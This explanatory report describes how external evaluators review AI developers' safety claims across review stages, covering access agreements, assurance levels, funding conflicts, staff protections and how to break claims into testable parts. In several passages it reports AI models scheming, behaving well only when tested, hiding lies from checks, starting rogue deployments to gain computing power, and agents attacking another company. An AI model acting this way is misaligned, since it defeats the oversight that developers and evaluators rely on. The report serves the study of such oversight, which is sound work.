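# How external evaluators should revise their trust in AI developers' safety claims from one review stage to the next

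## Who reviews AI developers' safety claims, and at what stages

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps some risk below a stated level. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these claims when they release a model. People outside the company have few means of checking them, because much of the evidence is confidential and much of the rest takes expertise to understand. An external evaluator, or reviewer, is a person or body outside the developer that checks these claims. The evidence almost always arrives in stages. Some test results come first, then a draft report, replies to questions, later a record of how the model behaved in use, and sometimes news of an accident. At each stage, the evaluator has to decide how much to revise its earlier trust in the claim.

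In 2025, for example, OpenAI publicly released the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's answers) of its model gpt-oss. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, so the refusals OpenAI had built in offered little protection. The safety claim was therefore that a malicious actor could not retrain gpt-oss to reach the level of biological or cyber capability that OpenAI labels High in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company attempted the retraining itself and then asked outsiders to review its method.

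Developers publish their safety claims in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and usually mentions evaluation results, though it may give few details of how the developer got them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In a risk report, the developer argues, with evidence, how large a given risk from its models is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These categories overlap, and a developer can put a safety case inside a risk report and summarise both in a system card.

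Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide check these documents. Most specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests what models know about biology, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that nobody gave it. Governments take part through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutes found problems before models were released and that developers then fixed them. Anthropic has also begun to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as an employee.

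### Checking the developer's work, or testing the model afresh

An evaluator can review the tests a developer has already run or run its own. The usual terms for this work come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which divides it into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. These are the clearest categories available, but they come from the companies under review, because the Forum is an association of leading AI developers.

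Confirmation starts from the developer's method. The evaluator may rerun some of the tests (replication), usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. Reruns tend to expose coding errors, biased scoring, and results that change when someone rewords the prompt slightly. In a methodology review, the evaluator checks, without rerunning anything, whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures. For example, a quiz about pathogens might measure the ability to build a weapon, or it might measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review misses faults that appear only when the test runs. In a holistic review, the evaluator follows the reasoning from results to conclusion and looks for flaws such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. The evaluator relies on documents, which describe how a safeguard should work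 and may be wrong about how it does work.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked external assessors to confirm its retraining experiments by examining the methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI says that few bodies outside the major developers have the infrastructure and skills to repeat such experiments. Over several weeks, it shared details of the retraining and transcripts of the evaluations, and collected recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published which suggestions it had adopted, with reasons for rejecting the others. This is a good record of engagement, though it rests on OpenAI's own account. The reviewers could identify weaknesses in the design, but because OpenAI ran the experiments, they could detect a faulty or missing run only if the shared material revealed it.

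Robustness assessment avoids that dependence, because the evaluator chooses the method. In open-ended work on GPT-5, METR measured how long a task the model could complete on its own, and SecureBio applied its own virology test. In adversarial work, testers attack the safeguards as a criminal might, for instance by wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agreement between independent parties who used different methods strengthens confidence in a safety property. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the safeguard is strong or only that the testers lacked time or imagination. Even a sound result may not generalize. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

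Supplementation means providing expertise that the developer lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The specialists devised and tried biological scenarios, then scored how much the model would help a novice. This exercise is hard to classify because the specialists chose the scenarios, but OpenAI used their scores in its own assessment. An evaluator who finds such a panel in a system card should probably count it as part of the developer's evidence rather than as a check on it.

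Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for evaluation bodies and want more auditing, instead distinguish verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both. They want auditors to look at the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a reviewer who tests one component can easily misjudge the risk from the rest.

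### What reaches the evaluator at each stage

A review stage is a point at which the evaluator receives new evidence and records a judgement. The stages, in their usual order, are training, internal use, the draft report, answers to questions, release, operation after release, and incident. Incidents can happen at any time, including before anyone outside the company knows about the model.

Evaluators see the least during training. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are ready or nearly ready for public release, though some evaluators receive early checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) and a selection of internal results. This timing is unfortunate because a methodology review is most useful early on, while the developer can still redesign its tests.

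Internal use is nearly as hard for outsiders to examine. A company can use a model for its own research for months without releasing it, and outsiders can't learn about that model by testing public products. Regulators will soon see a little more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so independent evaluators will see them only if the developer chooses to share them.

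With the draft report, the evaluator receives the developer's safety argument and, ideally, the material behind it: the analysis of how harm could occur, the test evidence, and the thresholds that govern the developer's decisions. The evaluator then questions the developer. The Frontier Model Forum finds that holistic reviews work best when reviewers and developers go back and forth like this. Many of the replies are simply further claims by the developer, but they do show how it behaves under questioning.

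Around release, the evaluator may get hands-on access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards removed and sometimes with its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. But the evaluator usually has too little time. SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation bodies have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice.

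After release, anyone can test the public product, and many people do, some with bad intentions. Attacks that no earlier tester thought of may surface only then. Meanwhile, the system keeps changing as the developer adjusts the model and its surrounding software and as users find new purposes for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach conditions to their findings and automatically withdraw any finding whose conditions no longer hold.

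An incident provides evidence that no test can, but the official report may contain little detail. The Illinois act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The report need contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. Qualifying events include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. These reports are also exempt from freedom of information requests. An evaluator who wants the incident logs will have to ask the developer for them.

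### Whether the claim is true, and whether to rely on the developer's word

At every stage, the evaluator has to judge whether the claim is true, and whether the developer is competent enough to find unfavourable evidence and candid enough to report it as readily as favourable evidence.

Evaluators can conclude that a claim is probably true and still have reason to trust the developer less. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards prevent a model from giving useful help with a nerve agent. Outside chemists try for weeks to break the safeguards and fail. They then discover that two earlier internal tests had gone badly, and that the developer had fixed the fault and left both tests out of its report. The claim is probably true, but the chemists now have less reason to believe any other claim in the report that rests only on the developer's word.

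The Illinois act makes a similar distinction. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can therefore make a false claim without breaking the law, and an evaluator who shows that a claim is wrong has not shown that anyone was dishonest.

Current methods are much better at catching errors than deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out materially significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. If they are right, every verdict an evaluator can reach today depends partly on trust in the developer, and the evaluator should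 keep track of how much.

Evaluators can use terms from probability theory to track their confidence in a claim across review stages. The prior is the evaluator's confidence before a new piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Combining the two gives the posterior, the confidence the evaluator should have afterwards, which becomes the prior at the next stage. For example, passing a safety test should count as strong evidence if a dangerous model would nearly always have failed it. If a dangerous model would have passed just as easily as a safe one, the ratio is about one, and a pass should leave confidence unchanged, however thorough the test looks.

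Evaluators should have a separate prior for a developer's candour, because when a developer volunteers that a safeguard failed a test, they should become less confident in the safeguard but more confident that the developer is candid.

### Which reviews the law requires

As of October 2026, outside review is mostly voluntary. The clearest exception is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the enrolled text, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Nobody has to test a model, although the Washington Examiner's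 *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* described the fact-check as an audit of the models themselves. The comparable laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) don't require audits, Morrison Foerster adds. California's newer SB 813 tells a state agency to set up a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", but its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly leaves developers free not to use one. Under a companion law, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering from 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes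 a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A voluntary scheme in a federal executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday.

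## Agreeing access, independence and the right to publish

Before a review starts, the evaluator and the developer agree on what the evaluator may examine, how long the work will take, who pays for it, and who decides what gets published. These terms limit what any later finding can show. Evaluators who never see a model's training records can't say much about how the developer trained it, however carefully they test the finished product. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually settle these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they have considerable influence over the review's timing, scope and publication.

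Some evaluators publish their terms. METR (2026) opened its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It also said that OpenAI had provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. The list includes no earlier checkpoints or training records, so METR's results can't be used to establish how the model came to behave as it does. Because OpenAI had to approve the post, readers also can't know whether METR would otherwise have worded it differently.

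### How limited access leads to missed dangers and false alarms

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to the words of an answer. With white-box access, evaluators can study all the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt) and can train the model further.

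Limited access can easily lead evaluators to miss a danger. Suppose a model declines to explain how to culture a lethal virus. An evaluator who has only the public product can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Testing a version without refusals would show which is true. The chain of thought may also show that a poor answer came from a refusal rather than from ignorance. Public products also cap the number of questions per user, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may then collect too few answers for a statistically significant result.

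Restricted access can also cause false alarms. An evaluator who gets a surprising result on the last day can't rerun the test to check whether it was a fluke. One who receives a model without its safeguards, and is told nothing about them, may report a danger that no member of the public could reach. But developers have a strong incentive to correct false alarms, and usually have the evidence to do so. Nobody has the same incentive to point out a missed danger, so restricted access probably biases published reviews towards reassurance.

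Even evaluators with deep access can be short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The material was so extensive that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.

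Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by how much model access and information evaluators get. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, which suits a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret their levels as matching the code's three standards ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes).

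Developers have reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size and architecture, and that one who reviews several companies could carry know-how between them. They suggest borrowing protections from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and on-site reading rooms. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train the model on them, and a good score would then mean very little.

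### Levels of assurance

Access levels describe what the evaluator received, whereas the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much confidence the finished audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need research, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run early pilots with auditors and governments.

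An evaluator can have excellent access and still provide little assurance. Someone with white-box access to one model, for example, may be unable to check whether the company is using a more dangerous one internally. Stating the assurance level beside the verdict makes such gaps much harder to overlook. Choosing the right level for a given case is difficult, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and a company would prefer the public to read an AAL-1 audit as something stronger.

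### Whether testing only the final model comes too late

Most outside testing examines a model that is ready or nearly ready for release. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review the training run as well, because it is concerned about how scheming emerges. Detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and it isn't central to anyone's product. Apollo therefore proposes that outside specialists pool the expertise and work across several developers, an arrangement that would also bring Apollo more work. The specialists would inspect confidential records and publish only their conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than an outsider could, and that the plan works only if such reviews become normal rather than a favour from one company.

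There is another reason why waiting for access until the final model may be too late. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and recognise a test might behave well during the evaluation and differently in use. To address this, Apollo proposes deeper access, including white-box access. If Apollo is right, good results from the finished model may be worth little, and evaluators need to know what the training rewarded and how earlier checkpoints behaved.

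Earlier access is most useful for checking a claim that a problem never existed or that the developer has solved it. Suppose a model lied during tests halfway through training, and the developer penalised every lie it caught. If the final model passes its test, it may have become honest or it may have learned to lie only where nobody will notice, and the test can't distinguish these. Training records would at least show that the lying occurred and what the developer did about it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Lasting access to the same version of a model also lets outsiders repeat the developer's tests, which makes it harder for the developer to report only its best runs.

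Earlier access is much less useful for claims about anything outside the model. Developers often protect a product with filters, account checks and monitoring, and training records show little about whether these work. The records also cannot show what happens after release. UK AISI, the British government's institute, lists later changes that can make a model more capable, including new tools, longer context windows and discoveries by other researchers, and recommends testing at intervals throughout the model's life. A dishonest developer could also alter its training records or choose which run to open, so an outside reviewer would need an independent way to check that the records were complete.

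Apollo is therefore right about claims about how a model acquired its behavior, but reviewing the training run can't replace later tests. Early testing is also different from reviewing a training run. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but an evaluator can test an early checkpoint without learning anything about the rewards that shaped it.

### Money and conflicts of interest

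Nobody has settled who should pay evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic said that the work was urgent and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR relies on donors and accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it reviews employ thousands.

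Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator must also be able to publish an unfavourable report without fear of the consequences. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to return. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. That experience should make METR better at spotting weak arguments, but METR also has a relationship to lose. It has still published findings that were awkward for developers. Its staff reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, and in October they and a colleague from Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's.

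More than 200 other researchers want firmer guarantees and have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against company retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters. Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators should be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. The payments to Accenture are hard to reconcile with that standard.

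Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose all financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient reviewer. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants the government to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fathom helped to draft and two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes this idea. Without government oversight, Freedman told CNBC, evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would set a minimum standard, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from depending on one large client unless the law also changed who chooses and pays the evaluator.

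### From the September pledges to the signed agreements

Several companies had opened their internal systems to METR before any of them made a public pledge. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" to pursue their own goals, such as obtaining more computing power. METR placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic, where he found several weaknesses that a model could exploit. By studying four companies at once, METR could show that the problem wasn't limited to one. But the study needed all four to collaborate closely, and any of them could presumably decline next time.

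In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The companies offered less in private negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and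 conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it only redacted confidential information and wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. It also said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Readers can allow for redaction more easily than for editing, because a blacked-out paragraph shows that something is missing, while outsiders cannot tell when a developer has persuaded the evaluator to soften a sentence. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public data, although the investigators said that their main conclusions remained.

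On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. However, a bank can't decide whether to have examiners or who they will be.

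For METR, these terms come close to Amodei's pledge. Their main weakness is that they exclude model architecture. Some new designs might let a model reason at length without writing its thoughts down, and an evaluator who can't examine the design would find it harder to check a claim that the company can still follow the model's reasoning. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information than METR. In the lowest tier, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

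OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, the company said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms vary a good deal between the four:

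- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which the model is rewarded for successful results, and plans a separate assessment of the company's monitoring. It sets its own priorities within the selected run.
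- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the terms as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. He also thinks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and an evaluator should probably treat Goodfire's results as part of OpenAI's own evidence. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessment teams and that METR's assignment is, as OpenAI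 admits, "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

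Apollo's publication terms are better than the criticism suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are fairly close to METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's access is narrower, though. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. METR's work covers only the largest training run. That choice is reasonable, but a clean result wouldn't show that the other runs were clean.

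Restrictive terms are only weak evidence that a developer has something to hide, because an honest company with valuable secrets would also want restrictions. An evaluator should reduce its trust in the developer's candour more when a restriction protects no obvious secret, or when the company quietly offers less than it promised.

### Protecting staff who speak to evaluators

Employees often know which tests went badly and which records an outsider should ask for. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety research group Nightingale told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

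Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a list OpenAI has approved in advance, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on it. If an unlisted employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so that employee can't properly discuss a complaint about the company without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, except for information in the excluded categories. In a proposal published the day before Anthropic's announcement,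 METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October made these rules more important. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood. The third, Jasmine Wang, had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI. Before the dismissals, OpenAI's security staff asked all three to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with the investigation. The security staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him.

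Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Both deny sharing confidential information. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three believe the stated reasons were pretexts.

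OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information on more than one occasion, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's access in itself. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust without saying whether it had told the researchers what it was.

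The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers aren't neutral witnesses. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR in November. Korbak still regards the terms of the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

The effect on the remaining staff matters to an evaluator whoever is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If so, an evaluator who interviews OpenAI's staff and hears no complaints learns less from that than they would have a year earlier. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors, so that employees know before they talk to one whether they could lose their jobs for it.

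## Writing down the claim and what would count against it

Access is of little use until the evaluator knows exactly what the developer is claiming. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Most readers would take the phrase to mean more, but a model could score better and still be more dangerous in some way the tests don't cover. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported results that seemed to show a highly capable model, and usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. The evaluator therefore has to turn a broad assurance into statements that evidence could disprove.

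### Breaking a cyber claim into parts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which they took from an earlier template. The claim is almost impossible to test as worded, because the developer can decide afterwards which risks were acceptable. The template divides it into two subclaims. The first is that in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed, the system wouldn't help attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

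Barrett and colleagues then expanded the subclaim about novel attacks, using invented details. Part of their argument is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, and that an AI-enabled attack wouldn't cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. The seven-day limit depends on smaller claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency protocol.

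Most of the weak points are in the steps between these claims. The seven-day limit holds only if staff carry out the smaller tasks one after another without delay, so Barrett and colleagues write this down as a separate assumption. The $1 billion limit assumes that because no novel attack has caused that much harm in the seven days after its detection, an AI-enabled one won't either. They call this step a substitution, because it replaces the claim of interest with one that is easier to measure. Both are load-bearing assumptions, meaning that the conclusion would change if they failed. The historical one looks much weaker, since AI might let an attack spread faster than any on record. Barrett and colleagues also point out that their example counts only financial harm. An attack on hospitals could kill many people and cost far less than $1 billion.

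Almost every test result depends on certain assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list several in *Declare and Justify*, including that the developer has thought of all the important routes to harm, that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real activity, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They want regulators to require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and they think many of them can't be justified well at present. An evaluator can ask for the same list without waiting for a regulator.

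The evaluator also needs definitions of the claim's key terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, with little input from Google DeepMind, spent about four person-months on a safety case the company had published. DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers hadn't intended. The reviewers praised the clear structure of the argument but found that it never defined "severe harm". They had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The claim might well be true only under the narrower meaning.

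### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if upheld, leaves a claim unsupported. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which the shutdown example can illustrate. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a past emergency in which the shutdown took ten days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as incomplete logs of the shutdown test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the test may have gone perfectly, but on a quiet day with plenty of warning, and staff might still ignore the protocol under pressure.

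Searching for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports a conclusion one already holds. Someone first builds the positive case, where possible using steps in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Reviewers then look for defeaters, and the developer tries to answer them. Finally, the developer records any remaining doubts and judges whether the system is acceptable despite them.

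An open defeater, one that nobody has yet answered, leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. If the shutdown test doesn't show that staff would follow the protocol in a crisis, the developer hasn't established the seven-day limit. It therefore hasn't established that novel attacks pose no risk, or that the overall cyber risk is acceptable. This rule is strict because each conclusion in the argument needs all of its premises. It also means a developer can't offset one serious doubt with many good results on other points.

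A claim that lacks support may still be true, however. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case that builds on DeepMind's argument and publishes a table of its own defeaters, some of them still open. The paper explains that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, and doesn't mean that the case will fail. One defeater challenges the claim that the developer has identified all residual risks, because continued use of AI agents may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. The table rates this doubt as high and as one that more evidence can't resolve. The developer can only accept such a doubt openly or change its plans.

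The reviewers of DeepMind's case found a good example of a rebutting defeater. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so. The reviewers replied with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute DeepMind's claim, because a claim that something cannot happen fails if it has happened once.

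An evaluator with only a week can't investigate every doubt. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to withstand scrutiny, and how much work it would take to resolve them. They devised this ranking for developers, but it should suit an external evaluator with little time at least as well.

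### How small doubts add up

When a claim needs several things to be true at once, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues calculated this for a fragment of the cyber argument with only seven components. If the components are independent and each deserves 99.3% confidence, the confidence that all seven hold is

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952, or about 95%.

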